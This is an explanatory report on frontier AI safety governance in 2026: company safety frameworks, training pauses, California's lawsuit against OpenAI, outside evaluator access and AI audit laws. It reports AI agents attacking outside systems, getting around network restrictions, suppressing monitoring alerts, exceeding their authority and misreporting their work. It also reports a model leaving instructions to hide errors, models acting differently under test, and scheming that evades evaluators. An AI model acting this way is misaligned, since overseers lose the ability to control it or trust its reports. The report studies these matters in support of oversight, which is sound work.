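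The dispute mattered legally because SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework. OpenAI now addresses its legal duties in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and describes the *Preparedness Framework* as its own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires. A court might therefore find that breaching the older framework broke a promise but did not violate SB 53.

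### The first Critical model

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development, as its framework required.

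OpenAI made the rating official on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's staff worried that the answers were in its training data, so they built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In a separate assessment, it broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the computer running the browser.

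In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted a large training run for future versions four days earlier. So when the rule about halting a Critical model formally applied, OpenAI had already decided that it met the conditions for continuing. It did slow down in August, but while the rating was still uncertain. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August.

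OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first restricting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as monitoring, that might catch the attacker. But the example shows how much judgement goes into calling a risk "sufficiently" small.

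OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic pledged in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and on regular risk reports, such as the one METR reviewed in the autumn.

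A reasonable argument for this change is that less careful developers may overtake a careful one that stops alone. METR's original proposal had an exception for that situation. But the leading developers are usually close together, so a pledge that applies only to a company with a big lead will rarely apply to anyone. Anthropic also judges for itself how big its lead is.

Anthropic still stopped some work that summer, after its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its commitment to scaling safely hadn't changed.

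### What made the companies stop

The table compares the main stoppages of 2026 with what the companies had promised to do.

| What stopped | When | Trigger | Did a safety framework call for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and, by one account, Astra's abilities | Not clearly |
| Astra work without the stricter protections | From 7 August | A possible Critical rating | Yes |
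| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The attack and Astra's abilities | Partly |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | Break-ins during tests | No general pledge to pause remained |
| Training and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | An agent got around internet restrictions | It called for a review of the safeguards, not a pause |
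| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved on 28 September | Poor results in OpenAI's own tests | No, OpenAI applied its ordinary release standard |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's two-week pause to both the attack and the evidence about Astra, while its *Path to Astra* mentions only the attack. The attack was probably the main reason, because OpenAI had the same framework before the attack and had not stopped training.

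OpenAI's September pause in training had a clearer cause. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. An agent then did so, using a gap in the network controls to question a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August it had announced that, for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this alert was one of those, OpenAI missed its own deadline by about two hours.

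OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of self-restraint, because no known accident forced it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting honestly on its work. OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in TheZvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Employees therefore had some influence on the decision, although finding such problems was their job.

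Competition would normally push a company to release a model, and Anthropic had a strong new one on the market. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, and it planned to train future models from the same base as the one it shelved. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done is also a poor product. Sam Altman described the decision to shelve the model as routine. A harder test of OpenAI's safety commitments would be a model that customers loved and only the safety staff wanted to withhold.

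OpenAI attributed none of its stoppages to a legal order. The law may still have influenced the company, since state attorneys general were already pressing it for answers in August (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

### California sues

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His office accuses the company of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the statement quoted in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI had chosen to test in a flawed environment models it knew to be dangerous. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says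 it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents.

California's main claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both claims rest on law that is much older and broader than SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major developer had found. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

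Bonta's office bases part of its case on OpenAI's own assurances, arguing that the company misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight that it didn't provide. If a court agrees, a voluntary promise could become enforceable even where no statute requires a developer to make it. The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosures as evidence, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers may respond by keeping their promises, or by promising and disclosing less.

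The state has had trouble getting more information. Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the response included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

### Should the developer decide?

The best argument for leaving these decisions to developers is that they can act quickly on information nobody else has. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra one night and announced restrictions the next day. A regulator would first have needed access to the unreleased model. Developers can also change the training, while outsiders can usually only object to it. OpenAI also committed significant computing power to its new monitoring, which it estimated used roughly 20% as much as the inference (running of models) being monitored.

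The argument against leaving safety commitments to developers is that they judge their own compliance. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) gives an example from April. With six hours of expert work, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably got past GPT-5.5's protections against misuse for hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version before its release. The fix may well have worked, but the public had to rely on the word of OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model.

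These arguments apply to different decisions. Someone has to stop a dangerous training run within minutes, and only the developer can do that. Restarting the run or releasing the model is less urgent, so an outsider would have time to check the developer's reasons. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after its September pause began, and announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

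*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published two days after California sued, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The advisory group and the board committee may examine the decisions, but both belong to OpenAI or the foundation that controls it.

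## How outside evaluators examine a developer

Outsiders can check a decision by OpenAI's advisory group only if OpenAI gives them test results, models and staff time. Evaluators therefore start by negotiating access with the developer, and the contract largely determines what their final report can show. In autumn 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic offered evaluators more access than before, but on very different terms.

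### From contract to report

The evaluator and the developer first agree on a claim to test. "Our models are safe" is too vague to refute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the company's argument about misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer didn't intend) into eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist without Anthropic knowing.

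Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, based on its earlier models, its experiments with adversarial training, its training of the current models, and its tests of them. Each argument alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so a reviewer can ask whether the four are independent. For example, if models behave well because they recognise a test, that would weaken the argument from current tests and probably the one from earlier models.

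Next, the developer and the evaluator agree on how much access the evaluator will have. Black-box access only lets evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, while white-box access also lets them examine its internal workings. The two sides also agree on which version to test, since the public version may refuse questions that it could answer.

Developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, so they often place physical restrictions on access. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its internal agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

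The evaluators then run tests, read records and talk to staff. Employees can explain why a test exists or mention a problem missing from the records. "They help you find your blind spots," said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Sometimes a developer finds a problem just by preparing for an outside examination. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during hacking tests, and found three break-ins at outside organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched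 about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

After collecting evidence, evaluators must decide how well it supports the claim. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) grades the major claims in Anthropic's February report on three dimensions, including whether Anthropic provided adequate information. The reviewers also try to mark each place where their conclusions rest on non-public evidence.

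Readers need that kind of detail because reviews with similar titles may rest on very different work. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, but METR had to assume that the company answered many questions in good faith. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight".

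Even a careful test may not predict how a model behaves elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings of a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has found its models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. The company thinks this may happen more often than researchers can detect, so an evaluator can't fully correct for it.

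### Redaction rights

Before publication, the developer reviews the draft. Correcting factual errors at this stage is harmless, and Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to do so. It is harder to settle who decides what to leave out, and the 2026 examinations handled this in four different ways.

Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it made no redactions. The reviewers say their conclusions did not change, though they revised some wording and a point of method. That is reassuring about this review, but readers cannot see reviews that a company has vetoed.

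In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the company received a full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. This is a serious weakness, because readers couldn't tell whether the summary was complete.

For its November review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR could at least disclose that the company had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material.

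The terms for METR's team inside Anthropic are stricter on the company. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings and can redact only narrow categories of information agreed in advance. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covered. For example, the team might report that it disagreed with Anthropic about a risk and that the company had redacted the team's main reason for disagreeing. The public wouldn't know the reason, but a legislator would know to ask about it.

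### From finished models to training runs

METR's earliest examinations were tests of models shortly before release. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists work on GPT-4 and Claude from March 2023. METR tested an early version of GPT-4, but thought that to judge the model reliably it would also need to run experiments on the final version and do some further training of the model on its own.

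Testing before release then became routine. OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5 for risks that included deception, hacking and long periods of independent work. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said that outside assessors had received both early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final candidates for release. (A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.)

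Such tests can still come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that a company's staff could misuse an unreleased model, the model could cause harm by itself, and thieves could steal it. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier and forecast them before training. The attack on Hugging Face supported this argument, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test inside the company.

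Evaluators began to examine companies from inside in 2026. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. METR (2026) reports that the attacks exposed several new weaknesses, but none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on the model. The OpenAI pilot that summer was similar.

In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo Research argues that evaluators should also examine the training itself. The paper is mainly about scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding its intentions or abilities from its developer. Testers examining the finished model can catch a schemer only if it misbehaves carelessly or they understand its reasoning.

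A model might learn to hide that well during training. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning, halfway through training, that it should please the grader now so that it can pursue another goal later. The developer notices and trains the model on examples with more innocent reasoning. By the end of training, the model no longer writes anything suspicious. It may have lost the goal or only stopped mentioning it, and a test of the final version could find nothing wrong in either case. An evaluator with the earlier checkpoints could see when the reasoning changed and what the developer had done just before.

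Apollo distinguishes three kinds of access for this work:

- In **checkpoint evaluations**, the evaluator tests copies of the model from different stages of training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests itself, but an evaluator who works with the checkpoints directly can follow up on surprises.
- In **data inspections**, the evaluator studies the training examples, the simulated tasks and the rewards. This could show whether training repeatedly rewarded the model for scheming, which a separate test can't establish.
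- In **process reviews**, the developer shares a record of the problems it noticed and the changes it made in response. Each change may be reasonable, but many of them together could train a model to look safe.

Developers already study their training runs, but Apollo thinks their teams are rushed and mostly look for problems that would hurt the product. Even a thorough developer couldn't prove its conclusions to the public without revealing trade secrets. An independent evaluator could see the evidence and publish only the conclusion. The evaluator could also work during training, so the evaluation need not delay a release.

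Trade secrets are the main obstacle. A large set of training data is valuable only in bulk, so a developer can protect it by keeping the analysis on its own computers. An important training method is harder to protect, because it might fit in two sentences that an evaluator would remember. Apollo therefore suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data from between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

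The method is less certain to work. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and that nobody yet knows how to test for it properly because no one has seen a real schemer emerge. Apollo also intends to do these assessments, so it would benefit if they became standard. But there is some evidence that training records can reveal misbehaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI found this itself, though, so this example doesn't show that an outsider would have done better.

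### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is creating for outside evaluators. Those in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The third adds employee-level access, and only METR is in it so far.

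METR's six researchers have desks and laptops at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The researchers can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it will generally try to share the details when they matter enough. The team works separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

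SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and may get more access afterwards.

Accenture was the first evaluator that Anthropic announced, but its position is less settled than METR's. In September, Anthropic said that embedded specialists would have access "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. A month later, Anthropic described all its partnerships other than METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. METR was therefore the first to get the access that Anthropic had described in September.

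OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz quotes the terms of the most detailed agreement, under which Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training didn't give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red teaming don't bring out subversion.
3. Models haven't attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

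METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and can set its own priorities within that run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for gaps. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. If he is right, Goodfire isn't a third party in the strict sense.

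The table compares these arrangements with the summer pilot. A dash marks a term that the published accounts cited here don't give.

| Evaluator | Staff and duration | Scope | Access to employees | Publication and redaction | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto. Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can object publicly | METR takes none |
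| **SecureBio at Anthropic** | — | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | — | Needs Anthropic's approval | — |
| **Accenture at Anthropic** | — | Model tests, red teaming and safeguards | Planned, but limited in October | More limited than METR's | Anthropic pays |
| **METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot)** | One person each for three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents | Some technical staff | Public summary. OpenAI could redact, and evaluators couldn't disclose it | METR takes none |
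| **Apollo at OpenAI** | Six people for four months | Four claims about subversion | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect | — |
| **METR at OpenAI** | — | Misbehaviour in one large training run, then a test of monitoring | — | — | METR takes none |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | — | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | — | — | — |
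| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | — | Inner workings of models during training | — | Publishes some findings, but mainly informs OpenAI | — |

AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in their effort over five years, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government money should pay for such work in the long term.

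### Is OpenAI's access "employee-like"?

Like Mowshowitz, Von Arx thinks OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. In her reading, the four organisations have very narrow scopes and only two seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages.

Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees are also restricted. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, so someone with a complaint about the company's safety practices might reasonably keep quiet.

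Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team deleted some monitoring records before the assessment began. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the records. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to the deletion. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can publish the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it also gives the company a lot of control over whether true claims are published.

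OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a process for getting statements about what they learn informally.

The first part of this reply is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism. Altman's promise didn't depend on an industry standard, and Anthropic had given METR broader access a month before OpenAI signed its agreements. The second part is reasonable for a pilot, and UA.News reports that Apollo itself called the project an ambitious first step. It will be easy to check whether OpenAI approves the requests.

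However, narrow access can be deep. Apollo will get relevant code, training data, reinforcement learning results with the model's reasoning and rewards, and query access to intermediate checkpoints. This covers much of what Apollo had asked developers for in July. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

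Broad access can give evaluators more material than they can review. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell warns that "employee-level access means employee-level volume". Six people who can read almost everything may spend most of their time keeping up. Krell's firm sells security services, but his point holds for any small team. METR will have to choose which parts of Anthropic to examine, and its report will be much more useful if it lists the parts it left out.

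### What "no evidence" means

Suppose an evaluator investigates Apollo's third claim at a company and reports finding no evidence of subversion during internal use. The company's model has completed 100,000 tasks for staff. A reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model attempted subversion in 20 of those tasks and an 80% chance that it never did.

With narrow access, the evaluator sees a random 5,000 tasks and recognises half of the attempts among them. Each attempt then has a 2.5% chance of coming to light, so

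chance of missing all 20 = (1 − 0.025)²⁰ ≈ 60%

The reader should therefore lower her estimate only from 20% to about 13%:

(0.2 × 0.60) / (0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8) ≈ 0.13

With wide access, the evaluator sees 50,000 tasks. The evaluator now has a 25% chance of discovering each attempt and a 0.3% chance of missing them all. The same calculation gives the reader an estimate below 0.1%.

That is too optimistic, because it treats each attempt as a separate chance to catch the model. A capable schemer might disguise every attempt in the same way. If there is a 30% chance that the model's disguise would fool any evaluator, wide access looks much less impressive:

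| Access | Estimate if evaluators recognise half of attempts | Estimate if a perfect disguise is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (5,000 tasks) | 13% | 15% |
| Wide (50,000 tasks) | Under 0.1% | 7% |

Reading the remaining 50,000 tasks would hardly change the 7%. To reduce it, the evaluator would need a different kind of evidence, such as checkpoints from before the model learned to disguise itself.

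Readers can still learn something from an evaluation with narrow access. If the model had made 200 undisguised attempts at subversion, the evaluator would have missed all 200 less than 1% of the time, so frequent, clumsy subversion is unlikely. But all of this assumes that the 5,000 tasks were a random sample. If the company chose them, the reader learns mainly that it could find 5,000 tasks without an obvious problem. The finding also applies only to the models and dates in the contract, and a newer model might behave differently.

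### Four levels of assurance

A common scale would save readers from working this out for every report. Brundage and colleagues proposed one in January 2026, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Relies heavily on the company's information and mainly assesses particular systems | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
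| **AAL-2** | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| **AAL-3** | Takes still less on trust across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| **AAL-4** | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

To reach AAL-4, an auditor would have to establish, for example, that the company hadn't hidden a whole training run. Nobody can do this at present. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research into how it might work.

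Under the proposal, auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction. They would choose their own measures and disclose their financial relationships. They would also state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would expire when those conditions changed. The company's board would receive the full report even if the public saw a redacted one.

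On this scale, the pilot at OpenAI probably counts as AAL-1, because it examined one system for three weeks. Apollo's access to training looks more like AAL-2, but its four claims don't cover the whole company. OpenAI's four assessors concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so even their combined work wouldn't give an AAL-2 view of OpenAI's security or its products' social effects. SecureBio's review of a single chapter is also too narrow to count as AAL-2.

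METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2. It can examine incidents and company practices as well as models, and it doesn't have to rely on a prepared report. Whether it reaches AAL-2 will depend on how much of the company its six members manage to cover.

### Results so far

The embedded teams have published little that would test these judgements. METR's *Updates*, which lists its work up to 5 November, has no report from the team with employee-like access. The reviews of Anthropic that METR published that autumn came from other projects. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, began theirs before Anthropic announced the new terms. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, METR was also investigating the break-ins by Claude, but its list includes no report on them. SecureBio has published only a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk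 report.

Apollo hasn't said when its work at OpenAI will begin. If it started on the day OpenAI announced the agreements, its four months would end in mid-March 2027.

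## What happens when the law requires an audit

Apollo has access to OpenAI because OpenAI agreed to it, and OpenAI could refuse to renew the access after four months. A law that requires audits removes that choice. It also makes the auditor a regulatory intermediary, working between the company and a government that can punish the company.

How much a legally required audit achieves depends on whom the law covers, what criterion the auditor applies, who can do the audit and who accredits them. It also depends on who sees the report and what happens after a bad one. The table compares these details in New York City's law on hiring software, the EU's Digital Services Act (which regulates online platforms) and the newer rules on frontier AI.

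| | NYC Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act, Article 37 | EU code of practice | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who needs an audit?** | Employers whose software largely decides whom to hire or promote | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, with two exemptions | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Nobody |
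| **Criterion** | Selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, with no pass mark | The Act's duties and any codes of conduct the platform has joined | The model's systemic risks | The developer's own safety framework | State law or, for risk assessments, methods the verifier proposes |
| **Who does it?** | Someone with no role in the tool and no financial interest in the employer or vendor | A firm that does no related consulting for the platform in the year before or after | Qualified outsiders appointed by the developer | An independent third party hired by the developer | Registered auditors from 2029, some with an extra state designation |
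| **Who accredits them?** | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The law sets qualifications | A state agency |
| **Who sees the report?** | The public sees a summary | Regulators see it all, and the public sees a redacted version | The EU's AI Office sees the results in the developer's report | Regulators see a redacted version, and the public sees a summary | The client |
| **What follows a bad one?** | Nothing automatic | The platform must respond within a month, and the Commission can fine it for breaking the Act | The developer must reconsider the risk, and the Commission can enforce the AI Act | The attorney general can seek penalties for violations | Nothing automatic |

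The code of practice differs from the others because it requires outsiders to evaluate a model, but not necessarily to audit the company.

### Illinois and California

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, making Illinois the first state to require large frontier AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the revenue threshold for counting as a large developer. According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, the auditor must determine whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. Carahsoft, a government IT supplier, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

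At least one developer, Anthropic, helped shape these audits. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments clarified the auditor's qualifications, the audit's contents and the protection of proprietary information. The amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and an advocacy group called Secure AI, so it is hard to say who caused which change. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to Carahsoft, but the audit requirement doesn't apply until 2028.

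California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September, requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire an IVO. An IVO may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, announced that the law was "establishing independent, third-party evaluations", but described the framework as voluntary in the same press release.

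The companion law regulates auditors more firmly. From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the AI audits it covers, and they can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. California may therefore have a register of AI auditors before it requires any frontier developer to use one. That order makes some sense, since requiring audits achieves little when there are few competent auditors, but the state hasn't committed to that requirement. Virginia has been even more cautious, with a recent law on IVOs that imposes no requirements, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

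SB 813 also shows how much a nonprofit's idea can change on its way into law. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. An early version would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits if an approved body had certified them. Under the final text, a court may treat an audit as relevant, but not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm. Legislators also dropped the state commission on AI safety that the January 2026 version would have created.

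### How employers escaped Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City law has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

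Suppose a tool advances 80 of 200 men (40%) and 50 of 200 women (25%). The ratio for women is 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city sets no minimum, so the employer could publish the 0.63 and keep using the tool. However, discrimination law still applies, and a rejected candidate's lawyer could cite the published ratio as evidence.

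In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues tested whether employers were obeying the law. They had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 95% may not have broken the law by not publishing an audit, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that standard only if its output is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a human conclusion. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool does, and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided. If a recruiter glances at each application after the software has ranked it, the employer can claim that the recruiter's opinion counts for just as much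 as the ranking.

Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't distinguish an employer that is breaking the law from one that the law doesn't cover. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but only 9% if 200 did. The same problem arises in Dye's model of disclosure, where developers that withhold bad results look the same as those that never ran the test.

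The employer's discretion also makes the published audits a poor sample. An employer that gets a ratio of 0.63 has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters were in charge. If the city catches it, the penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, with each day of use counted separately. A lawyer might well think this a smaller risk than publishing evidence of discrimination.

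A more active regulator could have challenged some of these decisions. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had relied largely on complaints and received two. That isn't surprising, because candidates rarely know why they were rejected, and most of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline didn't reach the right department. The comptroller's staff also reviewed 32 companies in which the city had found one problem, and found at least 17 possible violations.

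Illinois has avoided the worst of this problem because a developer can't easily claim that its revenue is below $500 million, the way an employer can claim that a human made the decision. But the developer still has discretion over the audit criterion, because it writes the framework that the auditor applies.

### What the first platform audits found

The Digital Services Act gives auditors a harder job. Each year they must check whether a very large platform has met a long list of duties, such as explaining why it removed a post and assessing the risks its service creates. Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois law to these audits because both require a company to show that its processes work as intended.

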